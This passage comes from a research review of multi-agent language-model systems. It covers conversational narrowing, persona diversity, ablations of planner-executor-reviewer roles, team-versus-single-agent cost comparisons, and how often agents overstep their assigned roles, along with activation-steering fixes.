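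That reading goes beyond the data. Three arrows that all have a similarity of 0.888 to one another have an effective rank of about 2.2, so reporting the rank adds almost no information. More importantly, all three agents were solving the same problem, and any three correct solutions would share its quantities and most of its steps. Patel did not measure three agents with identical prompts, so we can't tell from the similarity of 0.888 how much difference the roles made. Another embedding model gave 0.908 on a subset of the problems, so the result also depends on which model is used.

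To use any diversity among the agents, Patel gave more weight to the votes of agents whose reasoning differed from the others', and let the agents see extracts of one another's reasoning before answering. This method solved 87% of the problems in one run, against 84% for a majority vote over five answers. In a second run, both solved 85%. Forcing the three embeddings to be at right angles did not help either, because it changed the weights but not what the agents had written.

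In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents keeps finding new subjects in a long conversation. They let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a task, and did this three times with each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the first block. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.192, although the agents kept introducing new words. In a comparison matched for topic and length, discussions between people on Reddit moved 0.14 further from their starting point on the same scale.

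Two other models rated how similar pairs of excerpts were in meaning, without seeing the distances. Their ratings largely agreed with the measure, falling as distance increased, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

Kong and colleagues then tried to keep the conversations varied. In one version, they gave the three agents distinct personas: one attended to sensations and small concrete details, one looked for patterns and built frameworks, and one treated the conversation as a developing story. The first was also told not to copy the others' style. Other versions gave the agents longer biographies, banned them from repeating earlier themes, or required each message to introduce a new historical topic from before 1900. None of these prompts reliably made the messages more varied in meaning, either within a conversation or between conversations.

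Each version had only three runs of 200 rounds per model, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The measure also pools what all three agents wrote, so it shows whether the conversation moved on but not whether a reader could tell the agents apart. Three very different characters who stayed on the same subject for 200 rounds could score as badly as three identical ones.

Changes outside the prompt did no better. Neither mixing models from different developers nor running five agents instead of three brought a reliable gain. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0 to the highest value tested increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the conversation's distance from its start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and much of the text was gibberish. Training a small model with rewards for diversity made separate conversations differ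 more from one another, but only because each kept repeating its own nonsense. A single model continuing from its own output narrowed in a similar way, so the narrowing does not require one agent to imitate another.

### Large populations of personas

If three personas are too few, a designer could try hundreds. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each combining up to 26 attributes such as age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. The models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and none was a leading commercial one.

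The study uses three measures because a population of personas can lack variety in different ways. Coverage is the share of human respondents with at least one persona close to them, where "close" depends on how near that person's most similar human neighbours are. Uniformity indicates whether the personas are spread out or clustered. Complexity estimates how many independent dimensions the answers vary along near each persona.

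No model matched the human respondents on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, at 80%, but its complexity was 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people. A role-playing model from MiniMax had a complexity of 22.3 and spread its personas evenly, but it covered only 6% of the human respondents because its personas varied in ways that people rarely do. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity for any model.

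The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. With Qwen3-32B, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored on average 13.7 standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Xiao and colleagues compared this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary groups of people. That comparison is too harsh, because people selected for being very high or very low on a trait would differ by much more. A gap of 13.7 is still enormous, and it means that personas with the same assigned level hardly varied.

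Many of the details in a persona also had no visible effect. When the personas introduced themselves, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 23% mentioned their social class. Across 131 moral dilemmas, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its answers. On 17 of them, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas.

Extra training on playing characters made results worse in both cases that Xiao and colleagues examined. Coverage fell from 47% for Llama-3.1-8B to 16% for a version trained on characters from literature, which chose the middle option for 84% of the questionnaire. Yet that version's answers to the moral dilemmas were among the most varied, so collapse on one task does not predict collapse on another.

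### Differences that nobody assigned

The personas in that study answered alone. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) found that agents in a group can also come to behave differently from one another without assigned roles. It studied conversations among seven models from several developers, in which the group had to plan a project such as a food-delivery app. Each agent's system prompt contained only its own neutral label and those of the others.

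Two model judges marked each message for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing and making small talk. An agent's profile was the mix of behaviours in its messages. The average cosine similarity between profiles was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike Patel's measure, this one compares the kinds of contribution agents make, whatever the subject.

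Different models have different habits, but these produced distinct profiles only when the agents had some information about who they were or who else was present. When the mixed groups had an empty system prompt, the similarity rose to 0.89, about the level of the copies. Removing just the list of other agents made no difference, and removing just the agent's own label had no statistically significant effect.

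Names also affected how the agents behaved, even though a name contains no instructions. When the labels were the models' real names, the similarity between agents rose from 0.56 to 0.77, as all of them wrote more about technical matters and did less leading and agreeing.

El Kandoussi argues that these differences emerge from interaction, because only 4% of messages showed any of the behaviours when the agents worked alone, compared with 64% in groups. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with. The comparison between mixed groups and groups of copies is also flawed, because each mixed group included a defunct eighth model that posted error notices, and some of the others responded to these. The groups of copies did not include such a model. The study also did not measure the quality of the plans, so it does not show that unassigned differences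 amount to a useful division of labour.

Copies of a single model can also come to behave differently if they accumulate different histories. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. None had a task, and all had the same persona file, which described them as curious and easily bored. Their context was cleared every hour, but they kept notes between sessions. Eight climbed to the island's highest point. Another never set foot on a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures.

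All the agents had the same persona file, so it cannot explain these differences. Their notes explain at least some of them. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this technique, the average number of towers the agent built in a later test fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly noted that stacking blocks by hand was unreliable, and it built taller towers after that note was removed. Like the expert's procedure in the data-science tests, these notes contained a method. The researchers also ran five agents without the persona file, but they shortened the system prompt too, so that comparison cannot isolate the persona's effect.

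*OpenLife* (2026) describes a similar process among long-running agents that talk to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. Over time, the agents' unprompted messages diverged in subject. One agent became the most addressed by the others, and another contacted the others most. These agents did not all run on the same model, so some of the divergence may reflect differences that existed from the start.

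A plausible explanation for why these results differ from the narrowing that Kong and colleagues observed is that agents grow apart when their contexts fill with different information, and stay close when they keep rereading the same conversation. The agents on the islands each received the results of their own actions, while those in the closed conversations received only what they and their partners had written. None of these studies directly varied the information agents received. If this explanation is right, the outside information probably has to be relevant to what an agent is doing, because Kong and colleagues inserted random material into conversations every 30 rounds and the variety of meaning did not reliably increase.

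## Removing the roles from a working team

Deleting an agent's whole role prompt removes its duties and prohibitions, which deleting only the persona leaves in place. This shows how much of the team's organisation depended on the prompt. Yang and colleagues deleted the role prompts of their planner, executor and reviewer. They also made the opposite change by having the program enforce the roles.

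### One team in three versions

In each run, a single model played all three agents. The models were gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and the older Llama-3.3-70B, none of them among the strongest available in 2026. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss attempted 1,600 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 574 college science problems from SciBench. Llama attempted 400 problems, all from Omni-MATH. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions because, on a four-option question, a team that switches its answer after a rejection would be right one time in three by chance.

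In each cycle, the planner, executor and reviewer write one message each. If the reviewer approves, the program submits the team's latest answer to an evaluator, which is a copy of gpt-oss-120b that has the reference answer. A pass ends the run. After a fail, the evaluator writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, which all three agents see in the next cycle. If the reviewer declines, the program submits nothing, and the team starts the next cycle without new feedback. A run lasts at most six cycles. If the team never submits, the evaluator grades the team's final answer at the end.

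In the version with roles, the planner must not compute or state an answer, and the reviewer should approve only a complete answer of the right form. The version without roles gives all three agents the same generic prompt, which asks for a current best answer and a tag of "agree" or "continue". The third agent's "agree" counts as approval.

The enforced version keeps the roles but replaces free text with fixed message formats. The planner's format has no field for an answer. The executor receives the plan and the problem but not the shared transcript. The reviewer can accept the executor's answer but cannot write its own. All three versions have the same turn order and limit on calls.

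### What the team loses without roles

Removing the roles raised the share of first cycles in which all three agents stated a final answer from at most 12% to at least 85%, whichever model was used. The team became three solvers working one after another, a clear case of role collapse.

Most of the change came from the planner. Gemma-4's planner never stated an answer in the first cycle when it had a role, but did so 98% of the time without one. Gemma-4's reviewer stated an answer in 78% of first cycles even with a role, perhaps because approving an answer often involves repeating it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the division of labour depended on a single prohibition, the one given to the planner. Part of the rise in stated answers must come from the generic prompt, which asks every agent for an answer. But the planners did more than add an answer to a plan. Their messages had far more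 numbers in common with the executor's than before, so the executor was redoing work the planner had already done.

Removing the roles did not make the teams' first answers less accurate, so by the load-bearing test, the roles did not help with those answers. Gemma-4 was right on 1,284 of the 1,600 mathematics problems both with and without roles. Llama's accuracy did not change detectably, and gpt-oss was right about five percentage points more often without roles. The roles probably did not help because one model plays every agent, so a planner that solves the problem has no ability that the executor lacks.

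### The reviewer's control over submission

The team recovered from wrong first answers more often without roles. Yang and colleagues define recovery as the share of initially failed problems that the team goes on to solve. For gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, recovery was 0.222 with roles and 0.609 without, and final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without. Of the 236 problems that both versions got wrong at first, the role-free team alone later solved 89, and the team with roles alone solved 4. Recovery was also higher without roles in the other four combinations of model and benchmark, although the gap was smaller on SciBench (0.254 with roles and 0.419 without for gemma-4).

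The explanation starts with the reviewer's decision right, because an answer reaches the evaluator only if the reviewer approves it. Only the evaluator can tell the team that an answer is wrong and offer a hint, so when the reviewer declines, the team gets no feedback for that cycle. A team that submits less often learns less about its mistakes and has fewer chances to correct them.

| Model and benchmark | Submissions per failed problem, with roles | Submissions per failed problem, without roles | Failed problems never submitted, with roles |
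|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| Gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| Gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| Gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

The wording of the reviewer's prompt explains only part of this. One clause forbids approval in a cycle that has just received a fail, but it covers only 19% of the times gemma-4's reviewer declined to approve on Omni-MATH. More than half of its refusals came before the team had submitted anything. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it still declined 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model looks for flaws when told to criticise.

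*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports another strict reviewer, which rejected 35% of its own correct answers. The paper also describes an earlier Omni-MATH experiment in which a pipeline's reviewer was more precise than open discussion among peers (0.861 against 0.644). The pipeline still did worse, because useful criticism changed the next answer less often.

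To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts word for word but had the program submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 Omni-MATH problems, gemma-4's recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613, and its final accuracy rose from 81.8% to 91.0%. The reviewer was about as reluctant to approve as before, but it could no longer block an answer. The role-free team's recovery on these problems was 0.549. Among the problems that both teams first got wrong, each solved seven that the other did not. Most of the damage seems to have come from the reviewer's veto, since the team recovered well without it under the same role prompts.

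The role-free team might also have made better use of each verdict. To check, the researchers cut its runs short so that both teams had the same number of verdicts on each problem. The difference in recovery shrank to 0.009 in favour of roles (95% interval −0.014 to 0.033). This comparison is coarse because, when the role-structured team received only one verdict, the shortened role-free run stops at its first failure and cannot recover, so the two teams tie automatically. That happened on 141 of gemma-4's 236 shared failures on Omni-MATH.

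In another version, the role-free team never saw the evaluator's verdicts or hints. Gemma-4's recovery then fell to 0.051, compared with 0.222 with roles, and in 84.5% of its failed runs the team kept the same answer throughout. Comparing only these two results would make the roles look useful, because the role-free team lost the feedback along with the role prompts.

### Roles built into the message format

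The fixed format kept the planner from stating an answer, but the planner could still work one out. The format also made the reviewer less strict. Llama's team submitted 1.84 times per failed problem, up from 0.32, and its recovery rose from 0.014 to 0.139. Recovery also rose for the other two models, but those increases could be due to chance.

Runs that ended early offset the gains. An agent has to rewrite any message that violates the format, and the run ends once it has used up its retries. Running out of retries ended 8% of gemma-4's runs, 10% of gpt-oss's and 17% of Llama's, compared with at most 2.5% in any other version. With those runs counted as wrong, enforcement did not improve final accuracy with any model. Excluding the runs that enforcement ended would produce gains of 1.9, 3.6 and 4.5 percentage points, but Yang and colleagues had ruled that out before collecting the data.

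Hiding the transcript from the executor caused some of the trouble. When the researchers let the executor see it again on 400 problems, gemma-4's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, mostly because fewer runs broke down. Gpt-oss did not benefit detectably.

An early trial also shows that a format can distort a result. After 121 runs, the researchers found that the length limit had cut off 74% of the rejected messages. Unlike a free-text team, the enforced team could not carry on after a truncated message, so the researchers discarded the trial and doubled the limit.

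### How far the findings reach

The size of the recovery gap depends on an unusually helpful evaluator. It knows the right answer, can be consulted in every cycle and ends the run as soon as the team is correct, so a team loses nothing by submitting often. A good set of software tests is similar. If each evaluation requires an expert's time or a laboratory experiment, the evaluations saved by a strict reviewer could outweigh its drawbacks, but Yang and colleagues did not measure that trade-off. The evaluator's hints could also have given answers away. At most 2.3% of its failing verdicts contained the answer word for word, and excluding the affected gemma-4 runs barely changed recovery, but nobody checked for partial leaks.

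The main comparison is exploratory because the researchers added the role-free version with feedback after registering their analysis plan, though they wrote down its main analysis before running it. A second run with gemma-4 gave a similar recovery on Omni-MATH (0.586), but the difference on SciBench was no longer quite significant. The researchers ran the forced-submission test only once, with one model.

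The scoring program also had a defect. It graded the last answer a team submitted but recorded the last answer the team held, and the two differed in 17% of gemma-4's failed Omni-MATH runs with roles. Some of these teams ended with the right answer but had not submitted it. Counting them as recovered gives the role-structured teams a small but significant lead of 0.029 when the number of verdicts is equal. This recount would not remove the main gap for gemma-4, because it affects only 12 of the role-structured team's runs on the 236 shared failures, where the role-free team led by 89 to 4.

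### Teams against a single agent at equal cost

Even the role-free team had three agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have been enough. Yang and colleagues compared their teams with a single agent under the same limit on calls, using runs from an earlier data set. The single gemma-4 agent solved 86.9% of the Omni-MATH problems, more than the team with roles (84.6%) but less than the role-free team with feedback (92.1%). For gpt-oss, the team with roles scored 80.3% and the single agent 79.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite the shared limit, gemma-4's team with roles made an average of 6.8 model calls per problem, excluding those to the evaluator, while the single agent made 3.2.

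Yang and colleagues also cite a stricter comparison by David Dylan and colleagues (2026), who held the total number of model calls fixed. A team of planner, executor and critic did no better than a single agent after an evolutionary process had improved both. Tran and Kiela similarly found that single agents matched or beat teams at most reasoning budgets. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks. All used the older GPT-4.1 and had the same tools and answer format. At most one system had a higher average accuracy than the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. In TeamBench, where roles come with different permissions, Kim and colleagues found that the full team beat a solo agent by an average of only half a point, a difference that chance could easily explain.

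A team that helps a weak model may do little for a strong one, as the title of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) suggests. The paper reports an experiment with 260 configurations, which varied the model and the way agents coordinate but held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant.

Researchers define "equal cost" in different ways, matching systems on calls, reasoning tokens, maximum number of steps or money. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that studies reporting a benefit from teams seldom match computation. The choice of measure matters because agents in a team keep rereading one another's messages, so two systems can write the same amount of text while one reads much more and costs more to run.

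Some teams outperform a single agent on an equal budget. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single Claude Code agent, both running on the recent Claude Opus 5.5, tried to speed up a computation on an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the team had made it 2.13 times as fast and the single agent 1.65 times. In a second test, on Macs, the two had similar results at $200, which was all the single agent spent before the 20-hour deadline. The team worked faster and kept improving until it had spent $509. A team that works in parallel can therefore be useful when time is short, even if it achieves no more per dollar. These were individual runs, so the size of either gap is uncertain.

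Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared agent teams with single agents on building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort each. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agents' in only one of the four settings, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI recommends weighing a team against raising a single agent's reasoning effort.

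A team's gains also do not necessarily come from its roles. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) used two sets of reasoning questions to compare methods, including self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. At equal computation, debate between agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and a method that combines several agents' answers beat it by 2.7. In both multi-agent methods, several agents normally attempt the whole question, so the gains do not require a planner or a reviewer.

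Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, came closer to separating the division of work from roles. A single agent checked credit memos against six requirements, while three agents without roles checked two each, with the requirements worded identically. On the three models whose single agent missed some defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with an explanation, which suggests that narrower assignments can help an agent notice things. The team also raised more false alarms. Liu then ran the single agent three times and combined everything the runs flagged. On the two Claude models, this was more accurate overall than the team.

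### Agents that choose their own roles

Designers could also let agents decide what to do. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising teams in more than 20,000 runs. In the centralised version, a coordinator read the task and assigned each of the other agents a role, and they then worked in parallel. In the sequential version, agents acted in a fixed order. Each agent read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out.

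With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential teams scored 0.875 for quality and the centralised ones 0.767, a difference of 14%. The sequential teams also scored about 12% higher with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that assigning roles in advance is a mistake and recommends giving agents a mission and a protocol instead.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of assigned roles, because it also changes what the agents can read. Agents in the sequential version see finished work, while those in the centralised version see only a plan. Results from another of Dochkina's versions suggest that what agents can read matters more than whether they choose their own roles. In that version, agents also chose their roles, but they did so all at once and could see only a record of roles from earlier tasks. In a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, these teams scored 0.503, below both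 the centralised teams (0.640) and the sequential teams (0.724). Dochkina attributes the low score to agents duplicating one another's roles because they could not see what the others were doing.

A more direct comparison of fixed and freely chosen roles, in teams of eight, found much smaller effects. Free choice raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that only strong models benefit from choosing their roles. But GLM-5 also chose its own roles in the sequential version, where it gained 12%, so that gain is better explained by reading finished work. All the tasks were synthetic, and models scored the results. The study only compared teams with other teams, so it cannot show whether a single agent would have done as well.

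Teams without assigned roles can also underuse their members' abilities. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents running on a mix of models discussed difficult questions as equals and then voted. Across five benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling them which agent was the expert did not close the gap. The study had no version with assigned roles, so it does not show that roles would have helped.

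### Removing whole agents

The strongest claims for specialised agents come from experiments that remove an agent entirely. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from public data. One agent clarifies the question, a second finds a dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes the report, while an orchestrator passes work between them. For a question about high blood pressure among adults, the first agent might define adults as people aged 18 or over and set the blood pressure threshold at 140/90.

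Their argument for dividing the work begins with how a language model reads its context. To process position i, the model gives every position j a weight:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, l)), summing over all positions l

Here s is a score for how relevant one position is to another. The weights sum to 1, so each extra position in the context takes some weight from the others, and Montazeri and colleagues argue that this dilutes the model's attention. The amount of dilution depends on the scores. If one relevant position has a score of 10 and all the others have 0, it gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only 18% among 100,000. The concern is therefore reasonable for very long contexts, but it supports using short contexts rather than separate roles, because a single agent that starts each stage with a fresh context would benefit too.

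To test each agent's contribution, Montazeri and colleagues removed one at a time "while keeping the orchestrator to fill the gap", using 50 questions and five models that are now old. A model judge then compared reports from the full and reduced systems without knowing which was which. The full system won on completeness in 80% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model, when the analysis agent was missing, and in 82% to 100% when the agent that finds datasets was missing. Even with gpt-oss-120b, the model that produced the best reports, the full system won 97.5% of comparisons on average. They conclude that specialisation is valuable however strong the model is.

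Removing an agent may have removed its tools as well as its role. Only the analysis agent ran code. If the orchestrator did not inherit that tool, the reduced system could not calculate anything from the data, whatever its instructions were. Montazeri and colleagues do not report whether the orchestrator received the missing agent's tools, or how many model calls each version made. They found that removing the analysis agent or the dataset agent often left the system with no meaningful output, while removing either of the other two mostly produced weaker reports. This pattern would be expected if the first two agents had tools the task required. These two agents also helped about as much on easy questions as on hard ones, which fits a missing tool as well as it fits the researchers' explanation that agents help to manage the workflow.

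Tools cannot explain every result. The agent that clarifies questions neither ran code nor fetched data, yet with gpt-oss-120b the full system won 98% of comparisons against the version without that agent. The gain may have come from the agent's instructions or from the extra model calls. The judging also favoured the full system, because the judge assessed completeness by deciding which report better covered "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions", which is close to a list of the four agents' jobs.

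One result points the other way. With GPT-4o mini, the judge preferred the version without the analysis agent slightly more often on factual consistency, and the full system won only 42% of comparisons. Factual consistency here meant that a report did not contradict itself and that its claims matched the evidence it presented, so a report with little analysis had fewer chances to fail. Montazeri and colleagues instead read the figure as a sign that this model depends on the agent for facts.

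The results of removing agents from TeamBench are also hard to attribute to roles. *Global Coherence* found that, across six models on 28 tasks, the pass rate fell by 11 to 14 points without the planner and by 11 to 12 without the reviewer. On a larger set of 155 tasks, using only Gemini-3 Flash, Kim and colleagues found that the average partial score rose by 5.5 points without the reviewer. These findings need not conflict, because the models, tasks and measures all differ. But as *Global Coherence* points out, the full and reduced teams differ in computation as well as structure. Giving the remaining agents the missing agent's share of calls and its access to files would help show what its role contributed.

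## Overstepping: doing another role's work

Agents overstepped their roles in about 40% of ChatDev tasks when they ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Other figures for overstepping range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

### What counts as an overstep

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang and colleagues (not the group that ran the mathematics teams) used GPT-4o to judge whether agents overstepped their roles. An agent could comment on another role's work but not do it. For example, a product officer could write that the programmer should save the scores to a file, but could not write the function that saves them. GPT-4o received the whole team's role prompts and one agent's output on a subtask, and labelled the whole output as overstepping if it contained a single violation. The researchers told it not to react to single words such as "code" or "test".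 They also labelled samples of ChatDev outputs themselves, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with it in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role.

The rule is only as clear as the role prompts. If no prompt mentions documentation, any agent can write it without overstepping. If two prompts mention design, the judge has no firm basis for deciding whose job it is.

An agent can also keep to its job but lose track of the task. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Focused*, studied this problem in debates, where several copies of a model take turns discussing a question. Debates drifted from the question in 76% to 89% of cases on text-generation tasks and in 7% to 21% of cases on highly complex tasks. Eight human experts read 170 of the debates that had drifted. The most common faults were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%), none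 of which requires an agent to do a teammate's job. A reviewer that fixes a bug, by contrast, oversteps its role while staying on task.

Some researchers use "role drift" for a wider group of problems than overstepping. *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (2026) presents a system called RoleFix and lists four signs of drift: boundary violations (such as a planner writing code), redundant work, conflicting decisions and futile debates. Only the first is overstepping by the judge's rule. Two agents may duplicate work because both were told to do it, and they may argue pointlessly while each does its own job. RoleFix reduced incidents of role drift by 67.4%, but this figure is for drift in the wider sense, so it doesn't show how much overstepping fell.

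### How often it happens

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, called MAST. One type is disobeying the role specification, in which an agent doesn't keep to its role's responsibilities and constraints and may even behave like another agent. In one example, ChatDev's chief product officer ends a discussion without the chief executive. This type made up only 1.5% of the failures, but Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 42.7% of ChatDev tasks with Qwen2.5-7B.

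The two percentages have different denominators. The 1.5% is role disobedience's share of the failure labels across all 14 types, while the 42.7% is the share of tasks with at least one overstep. A single run can have several labels. If every run had five, and role disobedience never appeared twice in the same run, it would appear in 7.5% of runs.

Model size accounts for much of the remaining gap. Cemri and colleagues found role disobedience in 45 of 100 ChatDev runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 4 of 100 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues found a smaller decline, from 55.9% of tasks with a very small Qwen2.5 model to 35.8% with the 14-billion-parameter version. The newer Gemma-4-31B never broke the planner's prohibition in the first cycle of the mathematics experiments. The four-in-ten figure therefore describes small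 models in ChatDev and is probably much too high for stronger ones.

Differences in definition are harder to weigh because they have opposing effects. The MAST category includes neglected duties, which the judge's rule leaves out, so it should catch more. But someone sorting failures into 14 types may ignore a harmless overstep or file a harmful one under another heading. A judge asked one yes-or-no question and told to disregard quality should flag both.

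The rate can nearly double even with the same model and framework. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of software descriptions, and they reported overstepping in 81.3% of tasks. They counted a task if an agent broke its role at least once in ten turns. Their rates depended on how strictly they read the marker that closes a ChatDev discussion. On a second set of tasks, the rate was 46.4% when they accepted only correctly formatted markers and 67.0% when they also accepted malformed ones. The two groups' experiments must have differed in other ways, since 97% of the finished programs ran in one study and 87% in the other.

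### Do agents overstep more as a run gets longer?

There is good reason to expect more overstepping later in a run, because the role prompt stays the same while the shared history grows. A 200-word role prompt makes up 10% of a 2,000-word context but only 0.5% of a 40,000-word one. Most of the added text is other roles' work, so after several rounds a reviewer's context may contain far more code than criticism. Since a language model continues the text it receives, the reviewer may then write code too. Any overstep also stays in the history, where it can serve as an example for later turns. Zhou and colleagues describe role prompts as "soft" constraints that weaken over long interactions, although they did not measure the weakening.

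If this explanation is right, an agent should overstep more often at turn 50 than at turn 5. There is little turn-by-turn evidence to test this. Yang and colleagues report rates per task and totals of overstepping outputs, and Zhou and colleagues report whether anything went wrong within ten turns. Neither kind of figure can show whether the rate rises from turn to turn. For example, a rate of 46.4% over ten turns could come from agents with a constant 6% chance of overstepping at each turn, or from agents that never overstep in the first eight turns and then have a 27% chance in each of the last two.

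The pattern across roles suggests that a long history is not the main cause of overstepping in ChatDev. Yang and colleagues found that the chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of 2,000 programming tasks, the chief product officer in 31.9% and the code reviewer in 18.5%. No other role exceeded 1.4%. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of the overstepping occurs when the chief executive and the product officer discuss requirements, before there is any code to lengthen the history.

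A simpler explanation is that the user has asked for a program, and the model starts writing one whatever its assigned role. The programmer can hardly overstep in that way, because writing the program is its job. Similarly, in MetaGPT, the other simulated software company, the product manager overstepped in 19.2% of tasks and the project manager in 15.7%, compared with 0.6% for the engineer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MetaGPT's architect (0.9%) and ChatDev's tester (0.7%) rarely overstepped, even though their jobs aren't to write the program either. These figures also don't rule out an effect of long histories, because ChatDev passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next, so its later agents don't see most of the earlier conversation.

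*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) does track stability over hundreds of interactions, but all of its data are simulated. Rath modelled 847 workflows, using behavioural characteristics attributed to GPT-4 and two Claude models from 2024, and rated them on a stability index from 0 to 1. The index dropped below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The decline accelerated from 0.08 points per 50 interactions during the first 100 to 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. These numbers make the idea of drift more precise, but they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that real agents drift at this rate or at all.

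The index would also be a poor measure of role adherence in a real team. Adherence is one of its 12 components and carries about 8% of the weight, so the index can fall for many other reasons. Rath defines adherence as the mutual information between agents and the types of task they handle, or how much knowing which agent acted reveals about the type of task. This measures whether agents specialise, even if they specialise in the wrong jobs. Suppose a planner and an executor act equally often. If the planner only plans and the executor only executes, the mutual information is one bit. If each does both jobs equally often, it is zero. If they swap jobs, it is one bit again, although both are now overstepping all the time.

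A direct test would give an agent the same request after a short or long history, and vary whether the extra text came from its own role or from other roles. That would separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of reading other roles' work.

### Steering a model towards its role

A designer can try to reduce overstepping by rewriting the prompt, checking the output or training the model. Yang and colleagues instead changed the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it writes. A role prompt shifts these activations in a consistent way, and their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering, strengthens that shift in one of the model's layers when the agent seems about to overstep.

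The preparation has two parts. The first finds the direction for each role. The researchers ran the model on N subtasks, each with and without the role prompt, and recorded the activations h of the last token at one chosen layer. The role's steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(with role prompt) − h(without role prompt)]

The second part trains a detector for each role. The researchers collected outputs in which the agent had overstepped and an equal number in which it had not, and recorded the activations at the end of each one. From these they fitted a simple formula that turns activations into an estimated probability of overstepping:

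p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

While the agent writes, the program recalculates p at every token and replaces the activations at the chosen layer with

h + α p v

where α sets the overall strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used α = 1.2. When the detector gives a probability of 0.05, the program adds only 0.06 of the steering vector. At 0.9 it adds 1.08, which is slightly more than the average shift that the role prompt itself produces at that layer. The remaining layers then work with the altered numbers.

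The researchers tested the method by running ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software descriptions that they had not used in the preparation. They compared steering with the original role prompts and three other remedies, and applied each remedy only to the three roles that overstepped often. The first of the other remedies added a reminder to the prompt, with one example of keeping to the role and one of overstepping. In the second, which was similar to RoleFix, GPT-4o checked each response and the agent rewrote any that overstepped. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 800 outputs per role in which the agent had kept to its job.

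| Method | Tasks with an overstep | Overstepping outputs | Quality score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt alone | 42.7% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 |
| Prompt with examples | 25.9% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 |
| Judge and retry | 15.3% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 |
| Steering | 7.8% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 |

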